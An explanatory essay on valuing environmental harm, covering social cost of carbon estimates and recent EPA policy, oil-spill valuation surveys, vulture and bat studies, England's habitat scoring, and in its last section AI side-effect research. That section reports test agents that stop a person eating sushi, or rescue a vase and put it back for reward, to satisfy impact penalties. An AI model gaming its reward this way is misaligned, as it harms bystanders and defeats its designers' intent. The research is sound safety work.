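In 2021 an American interagency group valued the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at $51, using a discount rate of 3%. Rennert and colleagues (2022) used newer science and a rate of 2% and arrived at $185, with a range of $44 to $413. Bilal and Känzig (2024) reported $1,056 in a working paper. Earlier studies had mostly compared countries in their own warm and cool years, whereas Bilal and Känzig measured how output changes when the whole planet is unusually warm. Such a year brings more extreme weather everywhere and disrupts trading partners. When Neal and colleagues (2025) included weather in other countries, their projected losses from severe warming by the end of the century similarly rose, from about 11% of world output to about 40%. However, there are few planet-wide temperature swings to study, and many other things affect the world economy at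 the same time.

The damage function can also depend on very little data. A prominent 2024 paper in *Nature* projected that climate change would cut world output by 62% by 2100 under high emissions. Critics showed in 2025 that the figure fell to 23% when they removed one country, Uzbekistan, whose economic records contained errors. The journal retracted the paper that December.

Leaving out harms lowers the estimates. Bastien-Olvera and colleagues (2026) added damage to coral reefs, fisheries, mangroves and ports to a model that had omitted it, and the social cost of carbon rose from $51 to about $97. Most models still leave out the intrinsic value of lost species, as well as war, forced migration and most abrupt changes, such as the collapse of an ice sheet.

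Moore and colleagues (2024) used 1,823 published estimates from 147 studies to examine which modeling choices affect the results most. Apart from discounting, much of the variation came from whether a model assumes that a hot year does lasting harm to economic growth, how it represents the Earth's climate, and whether it gives extra weight to losses among the poor. When they reweighted the estimates to match the assumptions experts considered best, the average was $283, with a 90% range of $32 to $874.

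The choice of whose damage to count can outweigh all of these, and it has nothing to do with climate science. During President Trump's first term, American agencies counted only damage inside the United States and used discount rates of 3% and 7%. They estimated the damage at $1 to $7 a tonne of carbon dioxide.

### What American agencies do now

Federal agencies had used the social cost of greenhouse gases since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). On 20 January 2025, Trump disbanded the interagency group behind it by executive order. Chemnick's *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (2025) reports that in May the White House told agencies to stop putting money values on climate damage unless a statute plainly required it. In a memo quoted by Argus Media, the White House budget office said it expected "few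 to none" of these analyses to be needed. It told agencies to do only the minimum the law requires in such cases and to count only domestic effects.

Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, repeats the order's claims that the calculation of the social cost of carbon has logical deficiencies, a poor empirical basis, and no foundation in legislation, and that it is too political. Clark adds that the uncertainties are too great. EPA soon followed the instruction. The analysis for its 2025 proposal to repeal limits on carbon from power plants put no value on the extra warming, as E&E News' *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor* describes.

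In January 2026, EPA (2026) announced that it would stop monetising the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone until it was confident enough in the modelling. The announcement came in its analysis of a rule on gas turbines that generate electricity, and EPA said it would still count the tons emitted. An internal email extended the change to every proposal from the agency's air office, according to The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026).

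One reason EPA gave was that its single best estimates had offered the public "a false sense of precision". It also said that effects become harder to estimate as the air gets cleaner, and that it wants to examine whether to treat harm below the legal limits separately from harm above them. EPA also objected to its own shortcut of multiplying tons by a national average value, because that assumes each ton does the same harm wherever it is emitted.

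This last objection is sound but limited. An average does hide differences between places, as the table of city and plain shows, but a model that includes locations solves that problem, and EPA already had one. When nobody yet knows where new turbines will be built, an average weighted by the likely sites is also the sensible estimate, according to Kaplow and Shavell's argument about uncertain harm.

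Hubbell and Krupnick reject the other reasons too. EPA routinely published confidence ranges and tested alternative assumptions, and expert bodies reviewed its methods many times. They say that the evidence on clean air supports a straight line with no safe threshold, and that some recent studies find a steeper effect at low concentrations. EPA acknowledged in 2024 that the line is less certain below 8 micrograms. The legal limit, which EPA had just lowered to 9, reflects a judgement about an adequate margin of safety, so it doesn't mark the point where harm stops. Hubbell led the EPA team that built the agency's software for these estimates, so he is defending his own work. Still, one of the paper's criticisms is easy to check against EPA's turbine analysis, which gives the costs in dollars but covers their uncertainty in a few lines, where EPA says that they may be too high. If uncertainty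 alone ruled out a dollar figure, it would rule out some of these cost figures as well.

An EPA spokesperson told The Daily Beast that not monetising an effect is different from not valuing it, and that the Biden administration hadn't monetised many pollutants either. The legal background partly supports this. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains that the dollar comparisons come from executive orders, while the Clean Air Act tells EPA to set standards without weighing industry's costs against monetised health benefits. Richard Revesz, a law professor quoted in KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026), argues, however, that officials can ignore benefits more easily when only the costs have a dollar figure.

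EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in February 2026 and most of those for power plants in September. It estimates that the power plant repeal will save $160 billion, according to *Environmental Protection Agency*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. *Hidden Costs of Repealing EPA's Carbon Pollution Standards for Power Plants*, a 2025 study of the proposed repeal by the research institute Resources for the Future, instead found a net cost of $128.9 billion through 2050, counting only health effects and the power sector's finances. The institute's later *Losing the Endangerment Finding* modelled the vehicle and power plant repeals together with a planned weakening of other vehicle limits, and estimates that they would cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050. Both of the institute's results depend on forecasts of electricity demand and on the link between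 emissions and deaths, which EPA now considers too uncertain to price.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticized the earlier analysis of the power plant rule for using a carbon value of about $220 a tonne and a 2% discount rate. It also argued that agencies should weigh domestic costs against domestic benefits. But most of the harm from US carbon emissions occurs abroad, so if every country counted only the harm at home, each would set its carbon price far too low.

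After a review in 2021, the British government valued a tonne of carbon emissions at the cost of the last reduction needed to meet the country's climate targets, which gave £241 for 2020, with a range of £120 to £361. This figure is the shadow price of a cap, so it depends on the judgement behind the target and doesn't use a damage function or any other estimate of harm. Britain does use damage estimates for fine particles, and its official values per tonne are much higher in inner London than in the countryside.

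### Whether a rough number is better than none

People who defend damage models often argue that a rough number is better than none, because a harm without a number counts as zero. A computer program does count such a harm as zero, as the factory in the first example did, but officials can consider harms and benefits that have no number. In 2024, EPA estimated that tighter limits on toxic metals from coal plants would bring $300 million in health benefits and $130 million in climate benefits, and cost companies $860 million, according to Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards*. A program that compared only those sums would have rejected the limits. EPA adopted them anyway, partly because of benefits it hadn't priced.

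The turbine rule shows how hard it is to use that freedom without a price. E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* puts the health benefits of EPA's 2024 proposal at up to $670 million. The final rule was weaker, and for some large, efficient turbines it relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides, gases that help to form fine particles and ozone. In EPA's lower scenario, each year's new turbines of this kind save $14.3 million in fuel over 30 years, at a 3% discount rate, and cost $3.9 million more to build. They also emit 47 more tons of nitrogen oxides a year. EPA's tables count the fuel savings for all 30 years but the emissions only until 2032, and without a price on the emissions, a reader cannot compare them with the savings.

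A break-even calculation avoids this problem. If the extra emissions last as long as the fuel savings and are discounted at the same 3%, their discounted total is about 920 tons. The net saving is $10.4 million, so relaxing the limit is worthwhile only if each ton does less than about $11,300 of harm. Judging whether the damage per ton is above or below that figure is much easier than estimating it exactly, and the answer could well differ between a turbine beside a city and one on a plain.

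The benefits and costs of a pollution limit often differ so much that a very rough estimate of the damage is enough to decide whether the limit is worthwhile. When EPA tightened the national limit on fine particles in 2024, it estimated net benefits of up to $46 billion in 2032 and as much as $77 in benefits for every dollar spent. Those figures imply a cost of about $0.6 billion. Even if EPA had overstated the benefits fiftyfold, they would still have exceeded the cost.

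Setting a price requires a more accurate estimate, because the decision depends on the size of the number and not just on which side is larger. In the factory example, a tax was better than no tax only if it was below twice the right rate. Under the same straight-line assumptions, a carbon tax of $51 would achieve about a third of the possible gain if the true damage were $283. A tax of $190 would do more harm than good if the true damage were $45. Both damage figures are within Moore and colleagues' range, so a rough estimate isn't necessarily better than zero.

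Zero is still a poor choice for someone unsure of the right price, because every estimate in that range is higher. Charging only for well-established harm, as a cautious regulator might for smoke, here means using a figure near the low end. Even an accurate price can make things worse if a system can switch to an unpriced harm, as the factory owner did when he dumped his waste in the river to avoid the tax on burning it.

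## Surveys and natural experiments: putting a price on lost habitat and species

A single price can cover every tonne of carbon dioxide, wherever it comes from. Habitat has no such common unit, since a hectare in one place doesn't replace a hectare in another. Officials sometimes let a polluter make up for damaged habitat by restoring some elsewhere. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, gives the extreme example of destroying all the wetlands of San Francisco Bay and restoring prairie in Nebraska instead. The bay's wading birds couldn't feed on the prairie, and people who walk beside the bay wouldn't benefit from it.

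Damage from habitat loss can also rise suddenly. Suppose a frog population needs at least 30 hectares of marsh to survive, and a company drains a 100-hectare marsh one hectare at a time. The population loses a few frogs with each of the first 70 hectares, then dies out after the 71st. A price based on the early hectares would be far too low for the 71st, and ecologists may not know where the threshold is until the frogs have gone. If no frogs live near enough to recolonise the marsh, the loss is permanent, so the price should also include the value of waiting.

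Many people also value places they will never visit. Economists call this passive-use value, and it leaves almost no trace in what people buy. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound in Alaska. Carson cites an estimate of $4 million for the lost recreation there. A survey of households across the United States put the passive-use loss at $2.8 billion, although only a third of respondents thought they were likely to visit Alaska.

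### The Exxon Valdez survey

That figure came from a stated-preference survey, in which people say what they would pay for something that has no market. The state of Alaska commissioned it for a lawsuit against Exxon. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) report in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* that they spent 18 months testing the questions before interviewers visited a random sample of American homes. About 75% of eligible households took part, giving 1,043 interviews.

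Each interview lasted about 40 minutes, and the interviewer spent almost half of that time explaining the spill with maps and photographs. The interviewer said that the oil had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds, that it threatened no Alaskan bird species with extinction, and that bird numbers would recover within three to five years. The interviewer then described a plan to prevent another such spill over the next ten years by having two Coast Guard ships escort each tanker through the Sound. The household would pay for the plan through a one-time federal tax of $10, $30, $60 or $120, an amount the researchers assigned at random. Support was 67% at $10, 52% at $30, 51% at $60 and 34% at $120.

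An advantage of asking people to vote on a plan at a stated cost, rather than to name a sum, is that nobody gains by lying if people think the government may act on the result and can make everyone pay. Someone who values the plan at $50 does best to vote for it at $30 and against it at $60.

The interviewer also asked about a second price, higher or lower depending on the first answer. From both answers, Carson and colleagues estimated that the median household would pay about $30. Multiplying this by the number of English-speaking households gave $2.8 billion. But a minority would pay much more, so the mean is higher than the median. A cautious estimate of the mean, $53.60, gives a total of $4.87 billion, and a curve fitted to the same answers gives $7.19 billion.

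The median shows what tax a majority would accept. A Pigouvian tax depends on the total harm to everyone, which has to be calculated from the mean, so $2.8 billion is too low for that purpose if people's answers are sound. The researchers made other choices that tended to lower the figure, such as showing no pictures of oiled birds and counting "not sure" as a vote against.

However, people voted on the escort ships, not directly on the damage. Some doubted that the ships would work, and others expected the next spill to be worse than the last. About 18% volunteered that Exxon or the oil companies should pay, and they were willing to pay much less than otherwise similar people. When Carson and colleagues adjusted for all three factors, median willingness to pay rose to $48.

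Exxon settled for $1 billion in natural resource damages and restitution, and spent more than $2 billion on cleaning up and restoring the area. Carson adds these together and describes a settlement of about $3 billion, close to the survey's estimate. Much of the $3 billion went to washing oil off beaches rather than compensating the public for its losses, so the match is less impressive than it looks. The Coast Guard later adopted a plan much like the one in the survey. Soon afterwards, an escort ship pushed a tanker with steering trouble away from the rocks.

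### What the NOAA panel decided

Exxon had sponsored research that concluded such surveys were unreliable. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to write rules for damage claims after oil spills, so it asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to advise it. The panel took the criticisms seriously in its *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993). In one experiment it cited, researchers asked some people about a hypothetical gift to keep water flowing in two Montana rivers, and asked others for actual money. More people offered to give when the gift was hypothetical.

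The panel also worried about how many such surveys there could be. A household might sincerely offer $50 to prevent one oil spill, but paying the same to prevent every spill, polluted well and hazy view in the country could use up its income.

The panel nevertheless concluded that the results of a careful survey were reliable enough for a court to use as a starting point in assessing damages. It said researchers should preferably interview people in person, pose the question as a vote and remind them of similar undamaged places. When unsure which method to use, researchers should choose the one that gives the lower value. The panel put the burden of proof on the survey's designers and said it would judge a survey unreliable if the answers didn't vary adequately with the size of the loss.

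It also suggested making the survey questions easier to answer. Market researchers find it easier to learn which of two products people prefer than how much they would pay for either. The government could therefore establish values for a few reference spills, and later surveys could ask people to compare a new spill with those, judging it, for example, worse than spill B but not as bad as spill C.

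### Answers that barely change with the loss

The requirement about the size of the loss was a response to results like those from a survey on birds that die in oil-filled ponds. On average, people offered as much to save 2,000 birds as others offered to save 20,000 or 200,000. People might care less about each additional bird, but it is hard to see why they would pay to save the first 2,000 and nothing more to save another 198,000.

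Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation*, call this the embedding effect, in which people give similar answers to questions that should get different ones. They argue that without a market to check against, a survey is credible only if its answers are consistent, and in particular if they add up. If a household would pay $30 to clean one lake and then, having paid, another $20 to clean a second, it should be willing to pay $50 for a programme that cleans both. Diamond and Hausman knew of no survey that had passed such a test. They concluded that people have no preferences about these goods for a survey to measure, so better surveys are unlikely to help. Respondents may instead be expressing general support for the environment, or enjoying the "warm glow" of giving.

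Carson replies that the bird survey was flawed. It described the three losses as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so a sensible person could have considered them all trivial. When another researcher repeated the survey with losses of 1% and 10%, people offered substantially more to prevent the larger one. Carson also counts 30 comparisons in which people offered more for a larger good. In two of the most careful comparisons, about pollution off Los Angeles and a conservation zone in Australia, they offered almost twice as much.

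Carson points out that students in an experiment also failed the adding-up test with coffee and pizza, though they clearly have preferences about pizza. That weakens Diamond and Hausman's explanation, but if values don't add up, the charge for destroying two marshes still depends on whether the regulator asks about them together or separately.

Carson's best evidence that surveys don't generally exaggerate values comes from 616 comparisons with actual behaviour, such as how far people travel to fish or what they pay for a house near a park. The surveys gave values 11% lower on average. But this check is possible only for things people use, so it can't show whether surveys are accurate about places people never visit, where regulators need them most.

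Hausman (2012) called the method "hopeless", and *From Hopeless to Curious?* (2013) answered that dismissing it was unwarranted while the debate was still going on. An OECD review describes the method as still controversial despite thousands of studies.

### The Deepwater Horizon survey

The largest attempt to meet the critics' objections followed the 2010 blowout of a BP oil well in the Gulf of Mexico, which released 134 million gallons of oil. *Economists Price BP Oil Spill Damage to Natural Resources at $17.2 Billion* (Kiderra, 2017) describes the survey that Richard Bishop, Richard Carson and their colleagues carried out for the government. Interviewers presented 3,656 adults with a prevention plan under which companies would drill a relief well alongside each new well, so that they could stop a blowout in days instead of three months.

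To test whether the size of the loss mattered, the researchers described different damage to different people. Some heard about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. Others also heard about harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles. The table shows the share who voted for the plan.

| One-time tax | Smaller set of injuries | Larger set of injuries |
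|---|---|---|
| $15 | 52.2% | 57.7% |
| $65 | 43.5% | 48.8% |
| $135 | 35.6% | 38.0% |
| $265 | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| $435 | 24.2% | 28.1% |

Support fell as the tax rose, and it was higher for the larger set at every price. To get a cautious average, the researchers assumed that anyone who would pay $135 but not $265 would pay just $135, and they treated the other prices the same way. The average was $136 per household for the smaller set and $153 for the larger. Multiplying $153 by 112.6 million households gives $17.2 billion.

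Adding dolphins, corals and turtles raised the average by $17, or 12.5%. Based on the published standard errors, that difference is about 1.8 times its standard error, so it is probably real but could be very small. It is harder to say whether it is big enough, because nobody knows how much more people ought to pay for the longer list. In *On the adequacy of scope test results*, Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) argue with critics of stated-preference surveys about how to judge this.

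The average also depends heavily on the people who accepted the highest tax. The 28% who voted for the plan at $435 account for about $122 of the $153. If one person in ten would vote yes at any of these tax amounts out of general goodwill, those votes add $43.50 to the average, and without them the total would be about $12 billion. The response rate was 48%, well below the 75% in the Exxon survey, though to check for differences the researchers also surveyed 1,492 people they had not interviewed.

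In 2016 BP agreed to pay $8.8 billion to restore natural resources, according to NOAA. The survey's results were available by then, but the reasoning behind the settlement is confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the results influenced it.

Both surveys give strong evidence that the public's loss was far above zero, but they are much less useful for estimating marginal damage. Dividing the Exxon survey's $2.8 billion by the number of dead birds gives $19,000 to $37,000 per bird, but people were also voting to protect mammals and the shore. A shipping company's program with that price in its objective function might cancel a voyage to save one seabird. If it used the bird survey instead, it would assign no value to any bird after the first 2,000.

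### What vultures and bats had been doing

Some species provide a service that people notice only when it stops. Researchers can then measure the effect on human health directly, without asking people what the animals are worth.

Indian farmers used to leave dead cattle for vultures, which could strip a carcass in less than an hour. In the mid-1990s a painkiller called diclofenac became cheap enough for vets to use widely on livestock. Even small residues in a carcass cause fatal kidney failure in vultures, and India's vulture population fell from tens of millions to a few thousand. Scientists didn't identify the cause until 2004, and India banned veterinary use of the drug in 2006. In the meantime, carcasses that vultures would have eaten rotted in the open, ended up in rivers, or fed feral dogs, which spread rabies.

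In a 2024 paper, the economists Eyal Frank and Anant Sudarshan estimated how the loss of vultures affected human death rates. They compared districts whose habitat had suited vultures with districts that had never had many, before and after the drug became cheap. If death rates in the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, any gap that opened between them is the effect of losing the birds. Death rates in the vulture districts rose by more than 4% relative to the others, or about 100,000 extra deaths a year between 2000 and 2005, which Frank and Sudarshan valued at $69 billion a year.

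The study infers where vultures lived from maps of suitable habitat, because nobody had counted them district by district, and India's death records were incomplete. Anything else that worsened health in the vulture districts at the same time would also distort the result, although increased sales of rabies vaccine and dirtier water are consistent with vulture loss as the cause. The dollar figure is less certain than the number of deaths because it also depends on the value assigned to a statistical life. The study uses about $665,000. With EPA's figure of $11.7 million, the loss from the same deaths would be about $1.2 trillion a year.

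In another 2024 study, Frank used a similar method for North American bats, many of which eat insects that damage crops. A fungal disease called white-nose syndrome appeared in New York in 2006 and spread from county to county, killing most of the bats in many colonies. Frank compared counties the disease had reached with those it had not. Farmers in the affected counties used 31% more insecticide, and infant deaths from causes other than accidents and homicide rose by about 8%. He estimated that 1,334 more infants died as a result between 2006 and 2017. He valued those deaths at $12.4 billion and the farmers' lost crop revenue at $26.9 billion.

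The spread of the disease had little to do with farmers' decisions, which makes the comparison more convincing. But Frank couldn't measure how much insecticide any mother or baby was exposed to. The evidence linking the chemicals to the deaths is that both rose in the same counties after the disease arrived.

Researchers could make neither estimate until the animals had largely disappeared. Before the vultures died, no Indian district had recently lost them, so there was nothing to compare. An official deciding whether to approve diclofenac for cattle in 1993 would have needed a figure that could be calculated only after the drug had killed the vultures. Even a price per vulture wouldn't have helped, because nobody knew then that the drug killed them. The studies also measure the cost of losing nearly all the animals, which doesn't show what losing the first tenth would cost.

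### Scoring habitat without a price

England has tried to protect habitat without putting a dollar or pound value on it. Since February 2024, the biodiversity net gain rule has required most developers to leave habitat with a score at least 10% higher than before they built, and to maintain the gain for 30 years. The score for a piece of habitat is

units = area × distinctiveness × condition × location.

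Distinctiveness runs from 0 for tarmac to 8 for the rarest habitats. Condition is 1 for poor, 2 for moderate and 3 for good, and the location factor raises the score by up to 15% in places that matter to local conservation plans. Newly created habitat scores less if it is difficult to create, far away or slow to mature. Each year of delay cuts the score by 3.5%, so habitat that takes ten years to mature gets 70% of its full score.

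Suppose a developer wants to build on a four-hectare meadow in poor condition, with a distinctiveness of 4 and no location bonus. It scores 16 units, so the developer has to provide 17.6. A new meadow of the same type that is easy to create and reaches good condition in ten years scores 4 × 3 × 0.7, or 8.4 units per hectare.

| | Area | Condition | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meadow today | 4 ha | Poor | 16.0 |
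| Meadow in the plan | 2.1 ha | Good, after ten years | 17.6 |
| New meadow if it never improves | 2.1 ha | Poor | 8.4 |

The plan satisfies the rule with about half the area. That could be a real gain if the new meadow turns out well, but the developer gets permission to build based on a promise that it will. A program that looks for the cheapest plan with 17.6 units would favour promises of high condition on small plots, since each step up in condition adds to the score and saves land. A low grade for the existing meadow would also cut the cost, and the developer usually hires the ecologist who assigns that grade. If the ecologist called the meadow moderate instead of poor, its score would double to 32, and the developer would need 4.2 hectares of new meadow.

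Sophus zu Ermgassen and colleagues found this pattern in plans from six councils that had adopted similar rules early. The plans reduced the area of non-urban habitat by 34%, generally in exchange for smaller areas of better habitat that would take years to appear. About 95% of the promised units were on or beside the development itself. The national register covers only habitat away from the site, so it is largely up to local councils to check the rest. England's National Audit Office warned in 2024 that councils might lack the capacity to do so.

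Developers may not keep promises that nobody checks. Researchers from the University of Sheffield visited 42 new housing estates in 2024 and found only about half of the wildlife features that developers had promised, with three-quarters of the bird and bat boxes missing. Those estates had permission under earlier planning rules, so the survey doesn't measure how well the new rules work. The 30-year commitments are also too recent for anyone to know whether the habitats will mature. In December 2025 the government announced that it would exempt sites smaller than 0.2 hectares from the new rules.

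Even if every developer kept every promise, the score would remain a proxy, because it measures habitat types rather than the animals that live there. A 2024 study in the *Journal of Applied Ecology* compared scores with field surveys and found that land with higher scores had more plant species but not more birds or butterflies. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, birds and butterflies are omitted attributes, and a developer who optimises the score has no reason to protect them. To guard against the worst trades, the rule requires developers to replace a rare habitat with the same type, and it excludes habitats that England classes as irreplaceable, such as ancient woodland, from the normal scoring.

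### Nature as an asset, and losses that money may not cover

The Dasgupta Review, which the economist Partha Dasgupta wrote for the British Treasury in 2021, argues that countries should count nature as part of their wealth. A wetland that provides $1 million a year in water filtration and fish habitat is worth $25 million at a 4% discount rate. If a company drains it to build a $15 million business park, national income rises by the value of the construction, but the country is $10 million poorer. The Review reports that between 1992 and 2014 the world's stock of buildings, machines and roads per person doubled, while its natural capital per person fell by nearly 40%, a loss that national income doesn't measure.

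This way of keeping accounts shows permanent losses, but it needs a value for each asset, so it has the same problems as the surveys and natural experiments. The $25 million for the wetland, for example, includes nothing for people who simply want it to exist. The Review also argues that where the effects of damaging an ecosystem are very uncertain, limits on quantity often make more economic sense than prices.

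Some critics think putting a price on nature is a mistake even when the price is accurate. The philosopher Mark Sagoff argues that people have preferences as consumers but also make judgements as citizens about what is right, and that a survey about payment treats those judgements as consumer preferences. The people who told the Exxon interviewers that the oil companies should pay may illustrate his point. Their objection was about who should pay, but the calculation counted it as a low value for the Sound. Willingness to pay also rises with income, so a total based on it gives more weight to what rich people want to save.

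Carson answers that refusing to set a value doesn't avoid the choice. Forbidding the damage by law treats the habitat as infinitely valuable, and leaving the habitat out of an analysis gives it a value of zero. The objection is stronger against selling permission to destroy something than against knowing what protection costs. A ban has a shadow price even if nobody calculates it, and the public can know that price and still decide to pay it.

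A government could forbid the company to drain the last 40 hectares of the frog marsh and charge it for draining the rest. An ecologist would need to estimate the threshold, with a margin for error, but nobody would have to put a price on a frog. If the company offered a large sum to drain one more hectare, the government would learn what the limit was costing and could ask the ecologist whether 35 hectares would be safe.

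## Controlled experiments: artificial agents and the harm they do to others

Researchers who study artificial agents can build a small simulated world, decide beforehand what counts as harm in it, and run it thousands of times. Economists, by contrast, could measure the effects of vultures only after most of the birds had died.

Much of this work goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2016. The paper describes a robot that breaks a vase while carrying a box across a room. The broken vase is a side effect, a change an agent makes to its surroundings that its task didn't require. A designer could subtract points for each broken vase, but a room contains too many fragile things to list. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggest a penalty for changing the surroundings in general, which designers could reuse across tasks. They add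 that the real aim is to avoid negative externalities, since side effects that everyone likes don't need to be prevented.

### Two impact penalties

Adding a term that penalizes smoke to an objective works like a tax on one known harm, whereas an impact penalty is meant to cover changes that nobody has listed. Suppose a robot starts in the top left square of a grid and has to reach the top right.

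| Robot | Vase | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Floor | Floor |

The robot earns 10 points for reaching the goal and loses one point for each move. If it maximises points, it takes the straight route, which breaks the vase but takes only two moves, for a total of 8 points. The route along the bottom row leaves the vase intact but takes four moves, for a total of 6.

In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a penalty called relative reachability:

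penalty = (1/n) Σₛ max(reach(b, s) − reach(x, s), 0).

Here n is the number of possible states of the world, x is the state the robot has brought about, and b is the baseline state to compare x with. The term reach(x, s) measures how easily the robot could get from x to another state s. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the robot can get to s at all and 0 if it can't, so the sum counts the states the robot has put out of reach.

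The grid has 11 states. While the vase is intact, the robot can stand in any of the other five squares, and once the vase is broken, it can stand in any of the six. The robot can reach all 11 states at the start, but only six after it breaks the vase. The penalty is therefore 5/11, or about 0.45. The detour keeps every state reachable, so it has no penalty. If the program subtracts the penalty once, when the vase breaks, any weight above 4.4 makes the robot take the detour, because breaking the vase saves only 2 points.

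Alexander Turner and colleagues developed an alternative called attainable utility preservation, or AUP. It gives the agent some extra goals, which the agent never has to pursue, and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the adjusted reward as

R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, a₀).

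R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for action a in state s, and λ is the penalty's weight. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to score on extra goal i after taking action a, and a₀ is a baseline action, such as doing nothing.

Suppose the robot has two extra goals in the grid: to reach the bottom right square, and to reach it with the vase intact. Each is worth one point, less 10% for every turn it takes. If the robot waits a turn and then walks there, it arrives on the fourth turn, so each goal is worth 0.9⁴, or 0.656. If it steps right instead, it breaks the vase but gets a turn closer, so the first goal's value rises to 0.729 and the second's drops to zero. Ignoring their signs, these changes add up to 0.729, which is 56% of the 1.312 that the two goals were worth together after waiting. If the robot steps down, both values rise to 0.729, and the changes come to 11%.

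AUP also penalizes the harmless step, because it counts gains in ability as well as losses. Overman and Bayati explain that this helps avoid giving the agent a reason to manipulate or preserve particular abilities. The extra goals don't have to mention the vase, though one of them does here. Turner and colleagues also generated goals at random, and a goal that assigns a random score to every state will almost always score an intact vase differently from a broken one.

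Neither penalty measures harm. A permanently cracked floor tile removes as many states from the robot's reach as a broken priceless vase. Smoke that clears by morning removes none, so the simplest version of relative reachability would not penalise it, though each ton did $30 of harm in the town. The method suits lasting losses, such as a drained marsh, much better. AUP can also penalise improvements, such as planting trees that make a neighbour's soil less salty.

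### Choosing the baseline

To decide what an agent has changed, the designer must specify what would have happened otherwise. This is attribution on a small scale, and Krakovna and colleagues found that the obvious answers are flawed.

One way to penalize an agent's side effects is to compare the world with its starting state. In one test grid, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a person who is going to eat it. An agent with this penalty took the sushi off the belt, because it couldn't restore the sushi once the person had eaten it. The penalty counted changes made by anyone, so it led the agent to keep the person from eating.

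Another option is to compare the world with what it would have been if the agent had never acted. In a second grid, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt where it would otherwise break. With this baseline, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so its survival counted as a deviation from the baseline.

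Krakovna and colleagues avoided both failures by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that step. But this baseline gives an agent no reason to clean up afterwards. If a robot opens a sluice gate above a marsh to get past it, the open gate is part of the baseline one step later, and closing it brings no reward. The program can penalise opening the gate only if it can predict the flood that will follow. By contrast, a factory owner who pays for every ton of smoke always gains by emitting less, whatever he did yesterday.

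All of these comparisons also depend on what the program records. If it records only the robot's position and the state of the vase, soot on the wall doesn't affect the penalty. An impact penalty can therefore cover a harm that nobody has named or assigned a specific penalty, but only if the program's records include the thing that changes.

### From small grids to SafeLife

The early tests used grids small enough for a computer to work out every state. In 2019 Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley released a harder test called SafeLife, based on John Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a board live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns points for building some patterns or removing others, and nothing for leaving the rest of the board alone. A separate score measures how much the final patterns differ from those that would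 have been there without the agent. The first agents, trained only to earn points, did their tasks well but caused large side effects.

Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli tried AUP on SafeLife in 2020. The board has far too many states for exact calculation, so they trained a neural network to estimate how well the agent could pursue a single extra goal, generated at random from a compressed picture of the board. The agent still completed its tasks and avoided many of the side effects, though it performed modestly worse. Surprisingly, one random goal was enough, probably because a careless move in SafeLife can alter much of the board and so is likely to affect almost any goal. The method might miss a harm that affects only a small part of a large world.

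Researchers later questioned whose abilities the penalty should protect. Relative reachability doesn't penalize a robot that locks a door and keeps the key, because the robot can still go everywhere, even though the family can't get into the room. In 2021, Parand Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues proposed that an agent's reward should include the future rewards it expects others to get. This comes much closer to accounting for externalities, but it requires an estimate of what the others want. In the same year, David Lindner and colleagues reviewed impact penalties and found that the baseline, the measure of change, and the weight are all difficult to choose.

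### Setting the weight from observed harm

In the vase grid, the critical weight of 4.4 is easy to find because we know how much reward the robot loses by taking the detour. In an unfamiliar task, the designer has to guess the weight λ. If λ is too low, the robot breaks the vase. If it is too high, the robot under AUP may never move, since AUP penalizes even a harmless step.

Overman and Bayati's method, published in May 2026, adjusts the weight while the agent works. They replace the extra goals with a panel of overseers, which can be smaller language models, and each overseer scores every available action. An action's penalty is the sum of the differences between its scores and those of the baseline action. After each action, somebody observes the loss ℓ, which runs from 0 for no harm to 1, and the program updates the weight:

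new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α).

Here α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and η scales each adjustment. With η = 0.1 and α = 10%, a harmful action raises the weight by 0.09 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01, so the weight stays level when one action in ten does harm.

This is essentially Baumol and Oates's procedure, with α as the standard and λ as the charge.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games with moral choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, played, and five copies of a weaker model judged each option on criteria such as harm and honesty. A violation counted only if another available option would have avoided it. The table shows the average over ten runs of 100 steps in one game.

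| Tolerated rate | Actual rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest option | 0% | 35.0 |

The loosest target cut violations by about two-fifths without lowering the reward. The strictest target removed most of the extra reward that the agent could earn compared with always playing safe. In a further test on programming tasks, the rate of harmful choices also stayed close to the target.

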